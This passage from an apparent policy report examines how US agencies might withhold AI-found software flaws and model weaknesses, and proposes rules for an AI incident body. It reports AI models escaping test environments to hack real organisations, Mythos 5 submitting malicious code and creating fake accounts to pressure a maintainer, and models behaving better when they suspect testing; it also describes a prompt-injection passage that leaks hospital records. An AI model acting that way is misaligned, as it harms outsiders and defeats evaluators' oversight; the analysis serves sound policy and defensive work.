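3. It passes selected reports to VINCE, an older platform run by CERT/CC, where coordinators and the router's maker can discuss the repair.
4. The maker writes a patch, and the clearinghouse helps to get it to the clinics and utilities that need it most.

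VINCE (the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment) dates from 2020, and CISA was already using it to coordinate disclosure, though some reports of the launch called it "VINTS" and described it as new. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that people should still send ordinary flaw reports straight to VINCE and report active attacks through existing incident channels.

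The third step matters most for withholding because Gold Eagle passes on only some of the reports. It may have innocent reasons, since many reports will be duplicates or false alarms, and maintainers were already asking Anthropic to slow down in the spring. But as of late July, the government had not explained how it chose which flaws to handle first. If the router report stayed at the second step for six months, the company that sent it would have trouble telling whether the report was in a long queue or the government had decided to keep the flaw secret.

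The clearinghouse also covers less than an AI incident body would. The order refers to software vulnerabilities, which do not obviously include jailbreaks or findings of dangerous capability. Anthropic's promise to tell the government about significant jailbreaks is separate from its promise to join the clearinghouse.

#### Confidentiality

When Gold Eagle opened, its administrators were still building a system to share information about flaws without leaking it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Two weeks later, K&L Gates noted that the government had published no guidance on the confidentiality of reports or how companies should take part. In early September, Wiley Rein's lawyers were advising companies to look for protection in whatever contract terms or policies the government might adopt.

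Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, helped build the intake platform. The institute is a federally funded research and development center, which does long-term work for a government sponsor, in this case the Department of Defense. Such centers must stay independent and free of conflicts of interest, which should make the institute trustworthy with confidential information. But K&L Gates points out that they must also fully disclose their affairs to their sponsors, which the firm thinks could complicate the confidentiality that companies expect.

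This does not show that the NSA can read every report. A duty to be open about the institute's affairs does not necessarily cover the contents of each file, and CERT/CC has coordinated disclosure since 1988, long before Gold Eagle. But a company deciding whether to report the router flaw has no published rule on whether the NSA could read its report.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides the main legal protection for companies that share information. If a company meets the act's conditions, it is protected from some lawsuits over what it shared, and the information is exempt from public records requests. The act was authorised only until 30 September 2026, after several lapses and short extensions in the preceding year. A senior White House official told The Record and other reporters that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". K&L Gates doubts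 that a report sent through a university's platform automatically counts as sharing with the government.

Researchers who find flaws depend on a different safeguard, a Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. Any administration can change it, and it doesn't stop private lawsuits.

This uncertainty could keep flaws from being fixed. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about how the government would protect companies that report voluntarily. He thought they might hesitate to report flaws, particularly those without a fix. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown, but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations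 decide what to patch first.

Barney was concerned about legal and regulatory trouble. Exempting reports from public records requests eases that concern, but also makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the government did with a reported flaw.

#### Offensive units and the VEP

Executive Order 14409 does not prohibit the clearinghouse from sharing flaws with units that break into computers, and the accounts of Gold Eagle's launch do not mention such a ban.

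The 2015 act comes closest to such a protection. It allows federal agencies to use information that companies share under it only for listed purposes, chiefly protecting computer systems and identifying threats and vulnerabilities, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack or prosecuting certain crimes. On a plain reading, the NSA could not take the router flaw from a company's report and use it to read a foreign ministry's files. But the act limits how agencies use the information more than which agencies see it, and it protects only reports that qualify. A company that sent its report in the wrong way might lose this protection along with the others.

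The order does not mention the VEP either. If an outside company reports the router flaw and everyone intends to disclose it quickly, the charter's exemption for researchers' reports probably applies, and the Equities Review Board would have no say. But the order tells Gold Eagle to discover flaws as well as receive reports, and a White House official said it would use models such as Mythos to do so.

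If government engineers scanned the router's software with Mythos and found the missing check themselves, the VEP would cover the flaw as newly discovered government knowledge, and the board could vote to keep it secret. It is less clear whether the VEP applies when company and government engineers work on the same scan. A clearinghouse created to speed up repairs would have little reason to ask for such a vote, but the NSA might. A public statement that every flaw handled through Gold Eagle goes to the maker would remove the doubt.

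### The NSA's use of Mythos

Almost everything the public knows about the NSA's use of Mythos comes from anonymous sources. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* cited two sources who said the agency was using Mythos Preview, even though the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organisations and named only 12 of them. One source said the NSA was among the unnamed organisations. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model, and the agency did not respond to questions.

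#### Microsoft's software

Around the end of April, unnamed officials told Bloomberg that the NSA was testing Mythos on Microsoft products and comparing it with other tools (summarised in Curry, 2026, *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). They said the model's speed had impressed the agency, but did not disclose which flaws it had found or whether the NSA already knew about any of them.

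The account also does not establish whether the NSA told Microsoft what it found. The agency had a defensive reason to run the tests, because the government uses Microsoft software, and the NSA had reported serious flaws to the company in 2020 and 2021. It could also have been looking for a new exploit like EternalBlue. The same tests could serve either purpose, depending on what officials decided to do with the results.

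Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, also had access to Mythos. If it scanned the same code, it may have found many of the same flaws, so the NSA would have gained little by keeping them secret for long. A software maker without access would not have had this protection.

#### The government's classified systems

In June, reports emerged that Mythos had broken into classified government systems, including the NSA's own. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) cites "a US official" as saying that this was a red-team test, in which friendly testers play the attacker, rather than an outside breach.

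Here the government had strong reasons to want the flaws repaired. The case also shows why a national security agency needs early access to such models, because if it had to wait for the public release, it might discover the weaknesses at the same time as its adversaries. But many of the products in classified networks are probably also sold to the public, and it is not publicly known how many of the flaws were reported to the companies that make those products.

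#### Reported offensive use

The Financial Times reported in early June that the NSA was using Mythos for attacks, with Anthropic's engineers on site. According to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026), two people familiar with the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up and adapted the model.

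Semafor and Ferreira also covered the story, but they relayed the same claim, so their coverage adds little evidence. The claim rests on two anonymous sources, which is about what Bloomberg had for its 2014 Heartbleed report, which the government denied. The new claim is easier to believe than Bloomberg's because the NSA's job includes breaking into foreign networks, and Mythos is good at that.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon does not make it implausible either. According to Axios, the company wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hacking a foreign government's network need not involve either.

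If the report is right, Anthropic's staff might learn what the NSA does with the model, and the company would be better placed than most developers to notice if the agency was keeping a weakness in the model secret. But the NSA would also be a customer that Anthropic might not want to upset, and the company's engineers would presumably be under secrecy rules.

By 24 June, parts of the NSA had lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Staff who lost access could find a jailbreak more valuable, at least if they could still reach some version of the model.

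### The October guidance on AI incidents

In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought there could have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

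The government responded in October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Department of Commerce. The guidance uses "super intelligence" (SI), now the government's preferred term for AI. The NSA's contribution came from its Super Intelligence Security Center, which the agency's website lists under its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, on the defensive side of the agency.

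The guidance is mainly about "SI control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's rules or security measures. The agencies also define a near-miss, which carries a foreseeable risk of becoming an incident. They set out ten practices, from limiting what an agent can reach to shutting it down and keeping evidence. The last three, on reporting, are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly.

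#### What a report could reveal

The definition of a control incident excludes many model flaws that would interest a spy. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a document counts as instructed, so if the hidden passage made the hospital model reveal patients' records, that alone would not be a control incident. A jailbreak by a user would presumably be excluded for the same reason.

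Reports of control incidents could still contain valuable secrets. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If a model escaped from its test environment through an unknown flaw, a full report would describe a working zero-day in a commercial product that a bank or a foreign ministry might also use.

The VEP's exemption for flaws found during incident response could apply to such a report, provided the agency receiving it meant to disclose the flaw quickly. It would be safer for the developer to tell the maker of the faulty product first, which fits the advice to coordinate with affected parties. The guidance lists that coordination before notifying the government, though the agencies do not present the list as a strict sequence.

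#### Who receives the report

The ninth practice is headed "Notify Government". The overview does not name an agency, and neither does the announcement by the NSA (2026), which urges all organisations using the technology to adopt the guidance. The choice of agency matters a great deal to the risk of withholding. CISA and NIST have no foreign intelligence mission, but a report to the NSA's center would go to defenders who work in the same agency as its hackers.

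The guidance also recommends that developers set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them, and that they partner with independent auditors and evaluators. An auditor who had seen the evidence could notice if the government received a serious report and did nothing. However, Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations for such work.

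Officials are still working out how to share information about incidents. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. It lists information sharing as future work, along with clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

#### Bills before Congress

Congress could decide by law which agency receives AI incident reports. The Congressional Research Service's July overview names two proposals on testing, but it does not describe either as sending incident reports to a particular agency. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft, would outline rules on transparency, assessment and security testing.

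Johnson links to coverage of another bill, which would create a federal body to investigate hacks carried out by AI. It would need reports from developers and victims, so it would be close to an AI incident body. Its value to people who distrust the intelligence agencies would depend on which department housed it and whether it had to share its files with the NSA.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

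The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, is part of the government's science and technology department, not GCHQ. But it does have links to the intelligence services. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the institute. If security ties were enough to keep a testing body quiet, the institute would probably publish little that was alarming about the leading models.

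In October 2026, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about one of its own tests. During the test that July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had left the model's internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. It reported that no harm resulted.

The institute then replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, although it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

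The institute had reasons to withhold this, because the test had affected an outsider and the institute had allowed the internet access that made that possible. It still named the model, and the developer knew enough to make its own assessment.

On 1 December the institute published a finding of dangerous capability, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models broke into its most difficult simulated company network without help in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no planted way in, but nobody was actively defending it and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

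Network owners can learn from this information that hardening a network may no longer be enough without people or tools watching for intruders, and that an attack could be cheap for someone who obtained such a model without its safeguards. The information does not show them how to carry out an attack. The classified American test might produce the same finding, but the order does not require anyone to publish it.

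The British reports are better evidence of how the institute handles dangerous capabilities than of how it handles flaws. GCHQ loses little when the public learns that a model is good at hacking, because it can still use the model. It would lose more if the institute reported a specific zero-day or a jailbreak that worked on a foreign ministry's system. The two OpenAI models did original security research during the test, and some of what they found could be useful against real products. The published overall result does not show how the institute handles such discoveries.

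### Evidence of withholding

These documents and press reports show that a security agency would have the opportunity to withhold knowledge of flaws in AI models and of software flaws found with AI. The NSA can obtain test results that it has to share only "as appropriate", and no published rule explains how the VEP applies to flaws the government finds with models such as Mythos. However, the sources describe no case in which an agency found a weakness in an AI model and hid it from the developer, or used AI to find a software flaw and kept it from the software's maker.

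The closest documented case is the Fable 5 dispute in June. By Anthropic's account, officials were slow to explain the jailbreak they knew about. But they told Anthropic there was a problem and forced it to act, which an agency would not do if it wanted to keep using the weakness.

The tests on Microsoft's software leave more room for doubt. An agency with both missions looked for flaws in a product that its targets also use, and the public doesn't know what it did with the results. The lack of a documented case of withholding is weak evidence that the agency disclosed the flaws it found. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for about five years before the public heard of it, and reports of its work with Mythos go back only to April. If Microsoft credited the NSA with reporting flaws found by Mythos, as it did for the certificate flaw in 2020, outsiders would know that at least some of them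 had reached the company.

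## Rules that could limit withholding by an AI incident body

Most of the rules an AI incident body would need already appear in proposals to reform the VEP. Over the past ten years, the government has adopted some of these rules but not others, and its choices suggest which ones an intelligence agency would resist.

### Attempts to reform the VEP

#### An executive order

In June 2016 Schwartz and Knake, two former members of the National Security Council staff, proposed putting the VEP into an executive order in *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure*. They thought the process was working well but pointed out that it had already lapsed once. It was only an agreement among the agencies, so an agency that ignored it would face few consequences, whereas an executive order would bind them all.

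Under the order, the government would publish its criteria and name the agencies involved and the final decision-maker. Officials would review each withheld flaw periodically and disclose it once it had served its purpose. Homeland Security would replace the NSA as secretariat. An agency that bought a flaw could no longer sign a non-disclosure agreement, and would have to acquire exclusive rights, including the right to tell the maker. An annual report would show how many flaws the government had found, disclosed and kept, and the average time it kept them before disclosure.

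Schwartz and Knake also wanted Congress to pay for finding more flaws than the agencies needed. Whenever the board let an agency keep a flaw, the agency would immediately start looking for a replacement, so that it could disclose the old one sooner.

The 2017 charter included published criteria, a list of members and a yearly review. But the White House did not adopt the changes that would have taken work away from the NSA or let outsiders check the results. The NSA stayed on as secretariat, and the public still gets no count of the flaws withheld. Flaws bought under non-disclosure agreements could still bypass the board, and no president has issued the order.

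CyberSecPolitics (2016) objected that the paper oversimplified the problem and that the VEP assumes a coherent national cyber strategy, which the United States arguably lacks. Without one, the board has no common way to compare the clinics' safety with the ministry's files. This is a fair criticism of how the board weighs cases, but a weaker objection to publishing totals or auditing the agencies, which would be useful under any strategy.

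#### The PATCH Act

On 17 May 2017, five days after the WannaCry attack began, members of the U.S. Congress introduced the *PATCH Act of 2017*, which would have written the Vulnerabilities Equities Process into law. The Department of Homeland Security would have chaired the review board and passed information about flaws to the makers of the affected products. The board would have published an unclassified annual report, and inspectors general would have reported to Congress on how agencies followed the rules.

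The bill would have closed several of the charter's gaps. It would have required agencies to submit any flaw that was not publicly known, including flaws they had bought, with no exception for sensitive operations. It defined a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit "to cause unexpected or unintended behavior", which would cover most jailbreaks. It would also have required the board to consider the risk to people in foreign countries.

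The bill would have made the process permanent, but in other ways it was weaker than the charter that followed it. It had no general presumption in favour of disclosure, and its membership was unbalanced. Four of the six permanent members would have been the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence. The other two were Commerce, which is clearly on the defensive side, and Homeland Security, which mostly is. Treasury and Energy would have joined only for matters under their jurisdiction.

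LegiScan's *US HB2481* (2017) records that the House bill died in committee, and ProPublica's *S.1157* (2017) lists no major action on the Senate version after the day it was introduced. In 2019, Congress passed a more limited reporting duty instead.

The main argument against the bill was that the process did not need fixing. FCW's *What the PATCH Act doesn't do* (2017) reports that former officials who had taken part in the process said it already had a built-in bias towards disclosure. Even if they were right, a later government could remove that bias. When the charter came out that November, Andi Wilson of New America warned that any administration could undo it "with the stroke of a pen" and urged Congress to pass a law like the PATCH Act.

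#### Moving beyond the VEP

Healey and Daniel argued in September 2026 that the government must change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations because so many are being found with AI. Daniel chaired the review board for that process under Obama.

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. If agencies using AI submitted 1,000 flaws a year to a board that meets monthly, the board would have about 83 cases per meeting, which would take almost 14 hours at ten minutes each.

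The government could cope by disclosing most flaws automatically and having the board review only the few that an agency asks to keep secret. Schwartz and Knake had already suggested letting officials at different levels decide different kinds of cases. Letting each agency decide alone would be faster, but it would give the NSA back its control over the flaws it holds. So far no public policy has replaced the 2017 charter.

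One objection to faster disclosure is that system owners can't keep up with so many patches. Hendrix and Faler describe outages in November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA, which suggest that hurried patching is breaking systems. Intelligence agencies may object for a different reason. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, warns that faster discovery could leave governments with fewer usable exploits, which would make each remaining one harder to give up. The replacements that Schwartz and Knake wanted would also be harder to find.

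Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cyber adviser, is more concerned with repair. In an abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, she calls for governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate patching and invest in automated repair. That would address the complaint about too many patches, but an agency could still decide not to report a flaw.

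### Safeguards and ways around them

Outsiders can detect withholding by an incident body more easily than withholding under the VEP. A researcher who reports a jailbreak can ask the developer whether it received the report, while perhaps nobody outside the government knows about a flaw that NSA analysts find. The incident body should therefore give each reporter a dated receipt and should never ask reporters to promise not to tell the developer.

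#### A bar on passing reports to offensive units

In a dual-mission agency, the same managers may be responsible for both repairing a weakness and exploiting it. The law would bar the incident body's staff from giving reports to units that spy or attack, and bar anyone who receives a report from using it for either purpose. The body would keep its files on a separate system that records who opens each file.

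A hint could defeat this safeguard. If a colleague told an NSA hacker to look at how a certain model reads documents, the hacker could use an AI model to search for the weakness and might find it within a day. The agency could then describe it as its own discovery. The access records would contain nothing unusual, because the hacker never opened the file.

A stricter rule would deal with this by applying regardless of how the agency learned of the weakness. If an offensive unit found a weakness that had already been reported to the incident body, the unit could not use it, and the developer would get the report on the usual schedule. But someone would have to compare the unit's discoveries with the body's files, which would require access to both.

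#### A deadline for telling the developer

Under the VEP, delay helps whoever wants to use a flaw, and a firm deadline would take away that advantage. It would also reduce the chance that an attacker finds the weakness while the developer knows nothing about it. If the chance of rediscovery is 50 per cent a year, as in the example of the hidden passage, the chance within *t* days is:

1 − 0.5^(*t*/365)

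That comes to about 0.6 per cent over three days and 16 per cent over 90 days.

An AI incident body could most easily evade a disclosure deadline by choosing when the period starts. If it started only after staff had confirmed a report, they could delay it by testing for months. The period should start when the report arrives, even though developers would then receive some false alarms. The body could also meet the deadline with a notice too vague to act on, such as a warning about "document handling", so it should have to send developers the technique itself.

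Some reports need different treatment, such as an employee's report that a developer is hiding a dangerous capability. The body has to protect the employee's identity, and telling the developer achieves little. In such cases, the deadline should apply to warning the network owners or health officials who need to prepare.

AI developers could probably meet a short deadline more easily than the volunteers who maintain much open-source software, because a few large companies make most of the leading models and host many of them.

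#### A presumption that only a named official can override

The VEP presumes disclosure, but a board makes the decision and the charter never defines the "overriding interest" that would justify secrecy. The European think tank interface would allow governments to withhold a flaw only for a "specific, justifiable reason". An incident body could require one senior official to record and sign that reason. If criminals later used the flaw against a hospital, investigators would know who had kept it secret and why.

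Personal responsibility can also encourage secrecy, because an official may fear blame for disclosing a weakness that was producing valuable intelligence. The body should therefore require a signature only for withholding, and disclose the weakness automatically if nobody signs.

Under a rule that requires a signature to withhold information, an official could still approve 30 cases at once in identical words, or avoid signing by calling the decision a "delay". The rule should treat any missed deadline as withholding and make every approval expire after a fixed period. Identical wording is harder to prevent, although an inspector would notice it.

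#### Outside members on the board

People endangered by the decision to keep a flaw secret have no representative on the VEP's board. Even the board proposed in the PATCH Act would have consisted entirely of officials. An incident body could appoint outsiders with security clearances, such as the head of security at a hospital group or an academic who tests models. They would know things the officials might not, such as how long a hospital takes to change its software settings.

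The host agency could weaken the outside members by choosing people who depend on it for contracts, showing them a summary instead of the file, or having officials settle the important cases before the meeting. Giving outsiders a majority would help only if they saw every case. Letting any one of them send a decision to the inspector might be more useful, since a single member could then challenge a bad decision without winning a vote.

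Outside members with clearances could not describe what they had seen, and the government could usually remove them by withdrawing their clearance. A fixed term and a right to appeal against removal would give them some protection.

#### Published counts

Britain's GCHQ set a precedent for publishing figures when it announced that it had disclosed 20 previously unknown flaws in the first quarter of 2016. Schwartz and Knake cite this figure and argue that totals don't reveal how an agency finds flaws, whereas details of a single flaw might.

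The published figures must account for every report, however. Suppose the incident body starts the year with 20 open reports and receives 400 more. It passes on 330, withholds four, rejects 60 as false or duplicate, and has 26 undecided at the end. If it published only how many it received, passed on and withheld, readers could not tell whether the other 86 were false alarms or weaknesses it was keeping secret. It should also publish the age of the oldest undecided report, because a body that wanted to hide a weakness could leave the case open for years.

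Publishing the number of withheld reports can reveal which ones were withheld when there are few cases. If the body received one report about a model in March and announced that it had withheld one report that month, the person who sent it could probably guess that it was theirs. The agency would dislike that, but the reporter already knows the weakness and has a good reason to ask why the developer has not fixed it. Quarterly totals across all models would reveal less.

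The government could also classify the figures. The PATCH Act required a public version of the board's report but allowed a classified annex, and did not prohibit putting the totals in the annex. A law for an incident body should list the figures that must be public.

#### An inspector with access to the files

Someone independent needs to read the files, because officials can publish false figures and break the other rules in secret. Schwartz and Knake wanted inspectors general and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, to audit the VEP. In Britain, IPCO already inspects GCHQ's decisions, and its question about combined risk is an example of what an outsider can notice.

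The inspector would depend on good records. Officials who agreed by telephone to withhold a report might write nothing down, and the host agency could refuse access to records by citing a sensitive operation. Test reports would catch some withholding that the records didn't show. The inspector could arrange with a developer to plant a harmless weakness in a test model, ask a researcher to report it to the incident body, and measure how long the body took to tell the developer.

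An inspector employed by the host agency might be reluctant to embarrass it. Reports sent only to the intelligence committees would reach few people responsible for hospital policy, so they should also go to the committees that oversee commerce and health. The PATCH Act similarly directed reports to the commerce and homeland security committees as well as the intelligence committees.

### Where to put the incident body

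These safeguards would be easier to enforce in some organisations than in others. The table compares three possible hosts.

| | Intelligence agency | Civilian agency with cleared staff | Independent body with a liaison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to secret threat information | Direct and fast | Good if the intelligence agencies share it | Limited to what the liaison may pass on |
| Developers' willingness to report | Probably low for weaknesses in their own models | Moderate, because some fear regulators and lawsuits | Probably highest, if the law protects their reports |
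| Risk of withholding | High | Lower, though other departments may ask for secrecy | Lowest for spying, but it may protect developers that fund it |
| Ability to keep secrets | Strong routines, with some serious leaks | Fairly strong | Weakest, unless it pays for secure systems |

#### The case for an intelligence agency

An intelligence agency can see things no other host can. If its hackers are inside a foreign group's network, they may watch the group test a jailbreak before using it. Staff in the same building could connect that jailbreak with a researcher's report and warn the developer the same day. A separate body might wait days for the agency to approve a summary, which might leave out the detail needed to make the connection.

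Speed matters more when a model acts by itself. If an AI agent escaped from a test and began breaking into companies' networks, responders would need to trace it through computers in several countries. The NSA already has the skills and legal authority to follow attackers abroad. A civilian agency would have to call the NSA anyway and could lose hours explaining what had happened.

Some secrets also need protection for a very long time. A method for getting a model to help design a dangerous virus may never be safe to publish. Intelligence agencies have guarded comparable information for decades, with vetted staff, separate networks and criminal penalties for leaks. A small independent body would attract foreign spies, and one break-in could expose every unfixed flaw in its records.

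Ian Levy's argument for keeping Britain's cyber defenders inside GCHQ also applies here, because defenders outside the agency may never learn of the weaknesses its spies find in AI models.

This case is strong, and it may be decisive for an escaped model. It is weaker for ordinary reports of model vulnerabilities, which the developer can usually repair without secret information. The agencies' record of keeping secrets is also mixed, since the NSA lost EternalBlue and Mythos reportedly broke into most of the NSA's classified systems. Above all, most of the benefits come from information that the agency gives to defenders, which it can share without reading their reports of unrepaired flaws in return.

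#### The alternatives

A civilian agency with cleared staff could receive most of the same warnings as a security agency. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a civilian department and has worked with the intelligence services, yet it has published alarming results about leading models. In the United States, Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) calls for "clear CISA leadership" of the wider system for handling flaws.

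Developers may hesitate to report to any part of government. Shane Barney, who raised the same worry about Gold Eagle, cited the SolarWinds cyberattack to GovCIO Media & Research as a warning of what companies risk. Developers would be more hesitant if the incident body's civilian host also regulated them. Denying regulators access to the incident files would help, though a developer should not escape responsibility for harm just by reporting it.

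An independent body could be more distant from both intelligence agencies and regulators. But if developers supplied most of its money, it might go easy on a company that wanted to hide a dangerous capability. It would also depend on its liaison, an intelligence officer who might bring useful warnings or mainly try to find out what was in the body's files.

Cryptography could reduce that problem for software flaws. In *EXTRUST*, Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) designed a system that lets governments check whether they are keeping the same flaws secret without showing one another their lists. Each government describes a flaw in a standard format that gives the type of weakness, the product and the faulty function. Their computers then compare the descriptions using multi-party computation, which reveals the result of a calculation but not each participant's input. Reinhold and colleagues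 assume that any participant may cheat.

One method for finding flaws that more than one party knows about was designed for rival states, on the reasoning that shared flaws are better candidates for disclosure. An incident body and the NSA could use the same method. A match would show that an outsider had found one of the NSA's secret flaws, so the NSA could no longer claim that "nobody but us" knew about it. The match would also warn the NSA that it was about to lose the ability to exploit the flaw, and it might hurry to use it.

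The method depends on both sides describing the flaw the same way, and Reinhold and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions of one flaw can differ. Jailbreaks would be much harder to match, because people can reword them endlessly and there is no faulty function to name.

A civilian agency with cleared staff and no power to regulate developers looks like the best choice for a country that has one. It would be somewhat slower but would have a much weaker motive to withhold knowledge of flaws. An independent body would be better where developers distrust the whole government. If nobody outside a country's intelligence service can do the work, the safeguards matter even more, and the ban on offensive use would have to come first.

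### A sample rule

A short rule for the incident body could combine the safeguards:

1. The body gives everyone who sends a report a dated receipt and never asks them to keep the weakness from the developer.
2. Within three working days of receiving a report, the body sends the technique to the developer of every model that the report names. If the report concerns a dangerous capability, the body also warns the people who must defend against it, without describing the method.
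3. Only the director may delay a notice, by signing a memo that explains who would come to harm if the body sent it sooner. Gathering intelligence is not a valid reason. The delay ends after 14 days unless the board, including most of its outside members, renews it once for the same period.
4. Until a technique is public, nobody may give it to a unit that spies or attacks, or use it for those purposes.
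5. Every quarter the body publishes the number of reports received, passed on, delayed, rejected and undecided, and the age of the oldest undecided report.
6. An inspector may read every file and send test reports, and tells Congress about any breach.

Suppose a researcher, instead of the NSA, discovers the hidden passage that makes AI models reveal other files. On Monday 1 February 2027 she reports that it works about three times in ten on the American model that hospitals use. It also works on the foreign model with released weights. The body sends her a receipt that day.

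On Tuesday the staff try the passage ten times on the American model, and it works twice. They don't need to know the exact success rate, so they send the passage to the American developer that afternoon. They also advise hospitals to limit which files the model can open, without explaining why.

The foreign developer should receive the notice by Thursday 4 February. But its government has a rule like China's and could demand an early copy, which its hackers could use to attack the hospitals. The director signs a memo delaying the notice until 18 February so that the American developer can repair its model first. The memo names the patients whose records would be at risk.

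Meanwhile, the staff ask the NSA's liaison whether anyone is attacking hospitals through their AI models. The liaison replies that a criminal group has started sending hospitals strange documents, and the developer speeds up its work. The staff never show the liaison the passage, but their question still gives the NSA a clue, because an analyst there who heard about it might start testing how the foreign model reads documents.

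By 12 February the American developer has changed its model, and the passage works on it only once in 50 attempts. The delay is due to end six days later. The NSA wants more time because a foreign ministry uses the foreign developer's model, but the rule doesn't allow a delay for that reason, and the outside members refuse to renew it. The body sends the passage to the foreign developer and tells American clinics that run its model to install the new version when it comes out. The figures for the quarter include one more report received and passed on, and one delay.

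If the NSA had found the passage on its own the previous autumn, the sample rule would not have required it to tell anyone before the researcher did. The Equities Review Board would have decided whether to disclose the weakness, if the NSA had submitted it.
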